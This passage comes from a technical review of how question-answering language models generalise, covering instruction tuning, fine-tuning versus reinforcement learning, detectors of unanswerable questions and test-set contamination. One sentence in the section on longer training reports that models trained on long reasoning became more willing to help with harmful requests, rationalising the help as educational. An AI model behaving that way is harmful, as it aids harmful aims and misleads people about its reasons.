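| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |

On the first two datasets, GPT-3 had to answer from memory, while the fine-tuned system in the last column could search for documents. The best fine-tuned system that also answered from memory scored 60.5 on TriviaQA and 36.6 on Natural Questions. GPT-3 beat that system on TriviaQA without having been trained on the dataset. On CoQA it came within three points of the human baseline, but on QuAC it scored 13 points below a much older fine-tuned system.

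GPT-3's score of 59.5 on SQuAD 2.0, listed in the "no examples" column, is not zero-shot in the usual sense. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports that, according to GPT-3's developers, the prompts included solved questions from the same passage as the test question.

Examples raised GPT-3's score much more on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in Natural Questions differ more from GPT-3's training text, and that many are about fine details from Wikipedia. They think tests with one example or none are the fairest comparison with people, since crowd workers often see a single example before they start. They made few such comparisons. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with many, while college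 applicants had averaged 57%.

### Describing the task in words

GPT-3 had not been trained specifically to follow instructions. Researchers next fine-tuned models on many tasks, each with a written description, and tested them on tasks whose descriptions the models had not seen.

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) started from the observation that people can do many different tasks just by reading the instructions and looking at a few examples, an ability that crowdsourcing depends on. They collected the instructions that the makers of nine datasets had given their crowd workers and split them into single steps, such as writing a question, answering it, or inventing a wrong answer. The collection, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks in six categories. Each task comes with a definition, examples of good and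 bad answers, and often a list of things to avoid.

BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, was fine-tuned on some of the tasks and tested on others. The scores are ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order.

| Tasks held out of training | BART without instructions | BART with instructions | GPT-3 with instructions |
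|---|---|---|---|
| Two from each category | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All question-writing tasks | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from the QASC dataset | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Writing QASC's questions | 20 | 56 | 33 |

Instructions helped in every case, and BART, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat it in three of the four. The exception is the case where BART had seen no task of the same category, which is the closest of the four to a new kind of task. Training on more tasks improved BART's results on new ones when it had the instructions, but made no visible difference when it didn't.

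BART models trained directly on each task had an average ROUGE-L score of 66, about twice the 32 that BART reached from instructions. Annotators who worked from the instructions on 240 examples from 12 of the tasks gave acceptable answers more than 96% of the time. This accuracy figure can't be compared directly with ROUGE-L, which gives a good answer a lower score if its wording differs from the reference answer.

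The models also used the instructions differently from people. Adding a definition to a one-sentence prompt raised BART's score on classification tasks from 7 to 50, which makes sense because a few examples seldom show where one class ends and another begins. The annotators found examples of bad answers useful, but removing them raised BART's score from 32 to 35 and GPT-3's from 24 to 44. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) later expanded the collection to more than 1,600 tasks. Its standard English split, which *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) also used, holds out 119 tasks of 12 types and leaves 757 for training and validation.

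### FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues applied the same idea to LaMDA-PT, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, a thousand times the size of BART. They fine-tuned it on 62 datasets, with about ten instruction templates for each. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN.

They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, including reading comprehension, translation and answering questions from memory. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not been fine-tuned on any dataset from the same cluster. They therefore trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving out that cluster and any others too similar to it. To test natural language inference, for example, they also left out the paraphrase datasets.

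The table compares the model before and after instruction tuning, both without examples in the prompt. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates. The last column gives the scores of a smaller model fine-tuned on the dataset itself.

| Dataset | Before tuning | FLAN | Fine-tuned on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 41.8 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA, without documents | 21.9 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
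| Natural Questions, without documents | 3.2 | 18.6 | 36.6 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 21.9 | 80.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11.1 | 40.9 | 83.4 |

With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3's no-example score on 20 of 25 datasets, but its transfer was still very uneven. It scored 79.5 on the original SQuAD and only 40.9 on SQuAD 2.0. A model that read as well as FLAN did on the original SQuAD but never declined to answer would score about 40 on SQuAD 2.0, and a model that always declined would score 50.

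Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions mattered or whether any broad fine-tuning would work as well. FLAN averaged 55.2 across four held-out clusters. A version trained with only the name of the task and dataset averaged 47.0, and one trained on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3. The last comparison is somewhat unfair, because that model had not been trained on instructions but was tested with them. Adding more clusters to the training mix generally improved results, with no sign of levelling off at seven.

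Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used a much smaller model, with 11 billion parameters, and more varied instructions. They invited researchers to write prompts, and 36 people contributed. In one prompt, an administrator of Quora wants to know whether two questions are the same and can be merged. They fine-tuned T5 on prompted datasets from eight types of task to make their model, T0, and held out the other four types: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses.

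T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of 11 held-out datasets, although it was about 16 times smaller. T0's training mix included question answering, so these results concern transfer from question answering to other tasks. FLAN's results are more direct evidence about question answering itself.

The two teams got different results with smaller models. In FLAN's tests, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. Sanh and colleagues found that the tuning improved a model with only 3 billion. They suggest that T5's different pretraining and their more varied prompts explain the difference, but neither team tested these explanations directly.

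Scores still depended heavily on wording. On RTE, a natural language inference dataset where guessing scores about 50%, GPT-3 had a published score of 63.5%. When Sanh and colleagues tested it with ten prompts, the published prompt scored 58.8% and the other nine had a median of 53%. Their own model, T0, scored 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a short text.

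Neither team tested people, but Brown and colleagues cite human scores for two of the datasets that both teams held out of training. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and 94.0% on Winogrande, a pronoun test. FLAN averaged 56.4% and 67.3%, T0 scored at most about 58% and 62%, and GPT-3 beat both models on both datasets. Instruction tuning had made models much better at new tasks, but they still scored far below people on these two.

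### Two readings of the gains

One interpretation is that training on many kinds of questions and instructions teaches a model to follow instructions in general, including ones it has never seen. Another is that broad training leaves fewer tests that are really new, because the more a model has trained on, the more likely a "held-out" task closely resembles something in its training.

The results for held-out clusters favour the first reading, as does the finding that extra tasks helped BART only when it had instructions. FLAN also provides a useful control, because its pretraining was the same before and after instruction tuning. Any test questions in LaMDA-PT's web pretraining data were there in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the rise from 41.8 to 77.4 on OpenBookQA.

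Instruction tuning may have taught the model something fairly modest, though. On a larger TriviaQA test set, LaMDA-PT scored 18.4 with no examples in the prompt and 55.1 with ten, while FLAN scored 55.0 with none. Tuning therefore raised the score about as much as ten examples did. Evidently the untuned model could already produce the answers but needed some indication that it should. Tuning that provides this is useful, since answering a question includes identifying what kind of response is needed, but it is a smaller achievement than teaching a model to reason about unfamiliar material.

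The second reading is that the models may have practised the tasks during pretraining. Wei and colleagues could keep a cluster out of fine-tuning, but not out of the 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia used for pretraining. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is exactly the training data a system needs to answer trivia from memory. TriviaQA's questions came from such sites, and it is the dataset in the table above on which GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned systems. GPT-3 may have had plenty of practice at the task even if it was given no examples from the dataset. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) found that GPT-3 models and several others did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones, even after allowing for difficulty.

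Brown and colleagues did not settle whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises them from pretraining, and they used "in-context learning" to cover both. Their best evidence for learning new tasks comes from artificial word puzzles. In one, a random space or punctuation mark is inserted between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 must recover the original. It solved 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Few web pages contain such puzzles, so it probably learned the rule from the prompt. But this ability was inconsistent, since GPT-3 solved fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, however many examples it had. GPT-3 also processes text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, which makes both puzzles harder for it than for a person.

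The second reading applies to people too. Sanh and colleagues held out natural language inference partly because most people can do it without training, but anyone who has argued with a friend has practised judging whether one statement follows from another. Such practice helps both people and models as long as the next task resembles the earlier ones. The two readings therefore predict different results only for tasks that resemble nothing in the training data, and in 2022 there were few good tests using such tasks.

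Developers now routinely test one general model on many benchmarks through prompts, without fine-tuning it on each. They check whether the test items overlap with the model's training data. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including school mathematics and customer-service tasks.

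The format of a question still affects such models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a language model learns to answer different types of question during pretraining. It could complete sentences with facts after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, and handle multiple choice after 99,000. A model that had learned a fact in one format could not always use it in another. By the expected point in training, it could answer open questions on only about half of the facts it could already give in some other format.

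## 2022–2026: What narrow fine-tuning does to broadly trained models

Broad training made models better at unfamiliar questions, but developers may still fine-tune such a model on one narrow dataset. This raises its score on that dataset, though it may make the model worse at some other kinds of questions. The BERT models of 2019, for example, got worse at SQuAD while they trained on TriviaQA.

In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues looked for this trade-off in more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the reference dataset, alongside 15 others: Miller and colleagues' four new test sets and 11 datasets from the 2019 competition. Some models were fine-tuned on all of SQuAD's training questions, and others on 16 to 1,024 of them. The rest were not fine-tuned, and their prompts included zero, one or four SQuAD examples.

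### Effective robustness

A model's SQuAD score predicts its scores on other datasets, so a high score on those datasets may only mean that the model is good in general. Effective robustness corrects for this by counting only the points above the predicted score.

Awadalla and colleagues plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 on the other datasets. Both axes use the logit scale, which works much like the probit scale:

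$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the score divided by 100, so scores of 50, 90 and 99 become 0, 2.2 and 4.6. On this scale, the models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD lie close to a straight line. If *x* is a model's SQuAD score and *y* its average elsewhere, then

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat{y}) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(x), \qquad \text{effective robustness} = y - \hat{y}$$

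where *a* and *b* describe the line and *ŷ* is the score it predicts. Fully fine-tuned models average about zero because the line is fitted to them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is −0.6 and *b* is 0.5. A model with examples in its prompt scores 80 on SQuAD and 62 elsewhere. The logit of 0.8 is 1.39, so the line gives −0.6 + 0.69 = 0.09, which corresponds to a score of 52. The model's effective robustness is therefore about 10 points. A fine-tuned model scores 90 on SQuAD and also 62 elsewhere. The line predicts 62 for a SQuAD score of 90, so this model's effective robustness is zero. It does as well as the first model on the other datasets, and its effective robustness is lower only because its SQuAD score is higher.

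The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two scored similarly on the other datasets. The gain from fine-tuning did not carry over to unfamiliar questions, though the fine-tuned model did no worse on them than the in-context model.

### What changed a model's position

Zero-shot and in-context models lay well above the line. For the zero-shot models, this is partly true by definition, because they had not trained on SQuAD and so had no advantage on it to lose. The in-context models were at a disadvantage because Awadalla and colleagues cut their test passages to 200 tokens, which must sometimes have removed the answer.

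Most other choices made little difference. The three main designs of language model all followed the same line when fine-tuned to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Among BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Methods that update only a small share of the parameters did not help, and neither did RXF or FreeLB, two training methods meant to make models more robust.

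When training examples were few, models that wrote the answer as text, using their pretrained output layer, scored higher on other question sets than their SQuAD scores predicted, but models that had to learn a new layer for marking the answer did not. For the GPT models, going from 16 training examples to 1,024 raised SQuAD scores but lowered effective robustness, the margin over that prediction. This doesn't mean their scores on the other sets fell, because the predicted scores rose with their SQuAD scores.

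Results on some question sets differed from the averages. Every model scored about as well on the new Wikipedia questions as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage, though two of the larger ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B, did.

### Imitating answers or earning rewards

These models are now old, and developers train current ones in two ways after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind discussed so far, trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. If the model gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *p(y | x)*, and *y\** is the given answer, the two aims are

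$$\text{supervised: minimise } -\log p(y^* \mid x), \qquad \text{reinforcement: maximise } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where *r* is the reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Supervised fine-tuning can pull a model towards wording it would never have used. Reinforcement learning only strengthens or weakens answers that the model already sometimes gives.

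Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards with arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. The other task was finding a route through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of computation.

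| Test with the new rule | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card-game figures are percentages of games solved, and the navigation figures are percentages of correct single steps. Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated the model's ability to navigate by the new rule. Reinforcement learning improved every score, but by only three or four percentage points in the card game.

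The paper's title overstates its results. Reinforcement learning's gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. On the text card game, the gain was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 with one. Reinforcement learning also needed supervised fine-tuning first, because the original Llama model gave long, rambling answers that could not earn a reward. But when Chu and colleagues started from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

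### Whether the skill was still there

A model that fails under a new rule may have lost the skill, or it may still be applying the old rule competently. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the model was instructed to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. A second test gave the same new instructions but accepted only the old words, so a model could succeed only by ignoring the instructions.

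The table gives the percentage of puzzles that a Qwen model solved. "Varied commands" means that each training prompt assigned random words to the four moves.

| Training | Old commands | Numbers | Numbers in prompt, old words accepted | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| Answers only, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 0 | 9 |
| Written reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 0 | 40 |
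| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 0 | 10 |

The model in the first row retained the ability to solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the list of commands because the list never mattered in its training prompts. When the commands were varied in training, the model followed the instructions. It improved on harder puzzles only after the training answers also included written reasoning.

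A Llama model showed the same pattern on both tasks. Qwen was the exception in the card game. It solved 23% to 25% of games with some new card values and 1% when only the old values counted, a loss that ignoring the instructions does not explain.

Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning if its data are varied enough. Their best results only partly support this, because the written reasoning in the training data came from another model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Neither they nor Chu and colleagues tested people, so neither study shows how well people adapt to a changed rule after thousands of rounds under the old one.

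### From mathematics to other tasks

Developers are more likely to train a model on mathematics, hoping it will reason better in general, than on artificial tasks such as card games and box puzzles. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models trained this way. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities more consistently than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

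The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies learned to reproduce a larger model's correct solutions, one with the larger model's long reasoning and one without it. The third was given no solutions to copy and was rewarded only for reaching the correct final answer.

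| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks | CoQA alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | 10.0 |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 1.7 |
| Supervised, short solutions | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 28.2 |

Each of the first three columns averages four benchmarks. For other reasoning, which includes code and science questions, the paper reports averages of 60.0 for reinforcement learning and 45.2 for short solutions, but the individual scores average 51.0 and 44.1. The non-reasoning tasks include CoQA, the set of question-and-answer conversations, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

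Both supervised copies improved on other reasoning tasks and got much worse on non-reasoning tasks. To find out why, Huan and colleagues compared each model's word choices with the original model's ranking of likely words. In a resignation email, the reinforcement-trained model departed from that ranking at 14 places. The supervised model did so at 158, often with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". It had apparently applied the style of a long mathematical solution to a simple request.

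GPT-3 reached an F1 of 81.5 on CoQA in 2020 without examples, so a much newer model's accuracy of 10.0 can hardly measure how well it reads. The score probably reflects how often the model gave a bare answer in the form the scoring program expected. If so, the fall to 1.7 and the rise to 28.2 are largely due to changes in answer style.

### Longer training and more solutions

Two studies from 2026 question how much supervised fine-tuning itself is to blame for weak transfer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 correct solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, transfer was about as weak as Huan and colleagues had found. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several unrelated benchmarks first fell, then recovered, and finally rose above those of the original model.

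| Training on mathematics | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 20,480 solutions, one pass | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 solutions, eight passes | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 solutions, eight passes | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Lower-quality solutions, eight passes | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |

With the same amount of training (second and third rows), repeating a small set of solutions worked better than going through a large set once. This is surprising if one expects repetition to make a model memorise. Answers tended to be longest when scores were lowest, and they grew shorter as scores recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first copies the length of the solutions and only later learns useful habits such as checking its work.

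The recovery had limits. Training raised the GPQA score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model, from 20.9 to 41.4, but its instruction-following score fell from 51.1 to 46.9. Smaller models gained little or got worse. Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to help with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the help was educational.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave supervised fine-tuning too little data. Their model made eight attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually has one solution per problem. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did worse with one solution per problem, but came close with about 39,000 correct solutions, as many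 as had appeared during reinforcement learning. Adding 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers made it match reinforcement learning, perhaps because many of those attempts contain sound intermediate steps.

The best supervised result, which beat reinforcement learning, came from training on a mixture of solutions, 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger one. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, which a small dataset mostly misses. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap between the two methods to the data, and tries to close it by filtering the training examples for models that handle images.

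So supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model. But a method that needs 90% of its solutions from a reinforcement-trained model still depends on reinforcement learning. The models in these experiments are also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and well behind the best models of 2026. None of the studies fine-tuned a leading model on one dataset and repeated the 2022 measurements, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

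### Detectors and query writers

Fine-tuning can also train a small component while the language model stays fixed. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect unanswerable questions for six current open models. Each classifier's input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a question. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

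Within a single dataset, the detectors averaged between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. Results between datasets depended on why the questions had no answer:

- Between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information, scores were 0.77 to 0.97.
- Between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, where the passage lacks the answer, they were 0.77 to 0.90.
- From SelfAware, which has questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", to the mathematics set SUM, they were 0.46 to 0.57.

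The last result may mean that models represent "nobody knows" differently from "the question leaves something out", or that the SelfAware detector learned to recognise a style of question. A classifier that saw only the words scored 0.94 on SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, transfer to SUM rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models but stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 in the other three. The researchers do not choose between the two explanations.

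The detectors failed differently on conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. Detectors trained on single questions usually signalled that the user had said enough one or two turns before that was true. Detectors trained on conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that counted the user's words.

In *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions*, Alekseev, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model to turn questions into queries for Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their system identifies the people, places and relations in a question before the model writes the query. They trained the model on three datasets and tested it on a fourth.

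When the query writer was given the correct people, places and relations, it did only a little worse on the unseen dataset than one trained on that dataset. The result was less encouraging for the complete system, which had to find these itself. F1 here measures the overlap between sets of answers.

| Test dataset | Trained on that dataset | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| QALD-10 | 27.6 | 29.4 |
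| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 30.3 | 20.8 |
| RuBQ 2.0 | 43.2 | 22.5 |
| PAT | 38.9 | 12.5 |

QALD-10 has only 402 training questions, so the 24,579 from the other datasets were at least as useful. On the other three datasets, the system lost between 31% and 68% of its score. It used the same tool to identify people and places throughout, so the tool alone cannot explain the loss. The query writer may handle wrong or unnecessary suggestions less well when the questions are unfamiliar. Testing one component with perfect input can therefore make a whole system seem to transfer better than it does.

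### Lost skill, answer style or a cheap rule

The three main explanations for what narrow fine-tuning does are that it overwrites general skills, that it teaches a style of answer that suits only one dataset, and that it rewards the simplest rule that works on the training examples. All three predict lower scores on other datasets, and all fit the finding that more SQuAD examples lowered effective robustness. Only experiments that change something other than the amount of training can tell them apart.

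The evidence that narrow fine-tuning erases a model's other skills is weaker than the word "forgetting" suggests. Ren and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, and its score for following instructions fell and then recovered. Mathematical solutions offer little practice in following varied instructions, so the skill had probably survived but stopped showing in the model's answers. Huan and colleagues' word-by-word comparison shows that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's output more than reinforcement learning did, but output can change without a loss of ability. Harsher conditions do seem to cause damage. After eight passes through low-quality solutions, scores for science, code and following instructions were all still below the original model's. Chu and colleagues also found that their model got worse at recognising the cards in an image as supervised fine-tuning went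 on.

Answer style matters for extractive models. In *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2024) took a BERT model trained on SQuAD, tested it on four specialised datasets and measured the length of its answers in characters. The fourth column below gives a rough upper limit on F1 based only on the average lengths, calculated as for QuAC earlier.

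| Dataset | Reference answer | BERT's answer | F1 ceiling from length | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 19 | 18 | 98 | 88.3 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 14 | 15 | 98 | 69.3 |
| COVID-QA (medical papers) | 93 | 29 | 47 | 42.1 |
| CUAD (contracts) | 120 | 34 | 44 | 15.0 |
| TechQA (technical support) | 157 | 18 | 21 | 9.2 |

BERT kept giving answers of roughly SQuAD's length, which could account for most of its low score on the medical papers. But on film plots its answers were the right length and it still scored 19 points lower than on SQuAD, and on contracts it reached only about a third of the ceiling. The older BiDAF network gave longer answers on contracts, marking an average of 5,261 characters, but still scored only 16.8.

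Newer models can also lose points because of how they write their answers. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, and 1.1 after supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. Random guessing would score about 10, so the 1.1 must come mostly from answers that the scoring program could not use, and it barely measures what the model knows.

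The shortcut explanation has the most direct experimental support, because Lin and colleagues predicted which wrong answers the shortcut would produce, and the model gave those answers. When they varied the commands so that the shortcut no longer worked in training, the model stopped using it. The unanswerability detectors provide a different kind of evidence. Training them left the language model's parameters unchanged, so it could not have overwritten anything, yet some detectors still failed on a new dataset. In three of the six models, removing the word cues eliminated much of that failure.

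These cases are simpler than ordinary question answering, where nobody can list all the rules that would work on the training set. A style of answer can also be a simple rule that works. On SQuAD, for example, marking about three words is nearly always a good choice. To check whether a fine-tuned model has lost a skill, a developer could put a few examples in the new format into its prompt and have people judge the answers. A recovered score would show that the model still had the skill.

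## 2023–2026: Whether models had already seen the questions, and whether rewording lowers their scores

A test of transfer assumes that the test questions are new to the model. SQuAD ensured this by splitting its questions by article and keeping the test answers private. But if a model is pretrained on much of the public web, its training data may include a test's questions, its answers and discussions of both. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can make a model seem to transfer well when the model is partly recalling text from its training data.

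### Repeated questions in older datasets

Researchers first measured the problem in datasets with public training questions. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined WebQuestions, a smaller set of search questions, and versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA that give the system no passage. The datasets' creators had split all three at random, so one person's version of a question could be in the training set and another person's version in the test set.

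Annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with training questions that had similar answers. Depending on the dataset, 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. Both questions in one pair asked who played Pink in *The Wall*, but one mentioned Pink Floyd and the other called *The Wall* a movie.

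The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder searches Wikipedia before it answers, while T5 and BART answer from memory. The last row is for a simple program that returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
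| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than the look-up program, and it almost never gave a correct answer that wasn't in the training set. The other systems' drop across the columns is harder to interpret. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and public figures, seldom appear in the last group, so its questions may be harder for everyone. Nobody tested people on them.

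Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, looked at what makes a new question hard. They broke each question into its question word, its verb, any names with Wikipedia pages, and other details. If *S* with index *q* is the set of parts in test question *q*, their definitions are:

- An overlapping question has all its parts in one training question *q′*, so that $S_q \subseteq S_{q'}$. Annotators also checked that the two were paraphrases.
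- A newly combined question has parts that all occur in training, $S_q \subseteq S_{q'_1} \cup \dots \cup S_{q'_k}$, but never together in one question. An example is "when is the next scandal episode coming out", where the training set asks the same thing about a different series.
- A new-entity question contains a name that no training question mentions.

On Natural Questions, Fusion-in-Decoder, which can search documents, scored 78.9 on questions that overlapped with the training set, 40.0 on newly combined questions and 47.7 on questions with new entities. T5, which relies on memory and cannot look up unfamiliar names, scored 81.5, 17.5 and 12.6. When Liu and colleagues replaced the new names with names from the training set, in both the questions and the documents, scores barely changed, so the unfamiliar names themselves were not the main difficulty for systems that search.

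### Why "unseen" became hard to establish

Both studies compared the test questions with a complete list of training questions. For a large language model, the list would have to cover trillions of words of pretraining text, which many developers do not publish. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes several ways test questions can get into training data. A web crawl may copy the dataset's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce its questions with solutions. Fine-tuning data may contain similar questions, and a developer may deliberately add test questions to raise a score.

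Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a known test. This removes exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Keeping a test private helps only partly, because researchers who test a closed model have to send the questions to its developer's servers.

Researchers have therefore used two tests that do not require access to the training text. They write new questions that closely resemble the old ones, or they alter the old ones, and check whether scores fall.

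### Fresh problems: GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents new questions written to match GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024, developers were reporting scores above 95% on GSM8K.

To build GSM1k, annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and then wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After a further audit, the team selected problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems they started with.

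The team also checked that the new GSM1k problems were no harder. They showed 19 people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and these people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. This second test gives only a rough human comparison of the two sets, since it measures speed more than accuracy and the small difference could be chance.

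Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models. Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model, dropped the most, by eight points from 43.7% to 35.7%. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families also did worse on the new problems. The strongest models hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9% and GPT-4 Turbo from 89.8% to 89.5%, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%. With test sets of this size, differences of two or three points can easily be due to chance.

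The drops also depended on the prompt. With different worked examples and a slightly different answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

To test whether memory explained the drops, the team measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test problems:

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

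Here *xᵢ* is the *i*-th token of a problem, *p* is the model's probability for that token given the ones before it, and *c* is the number of characters. A model usually gives higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave the test problems higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

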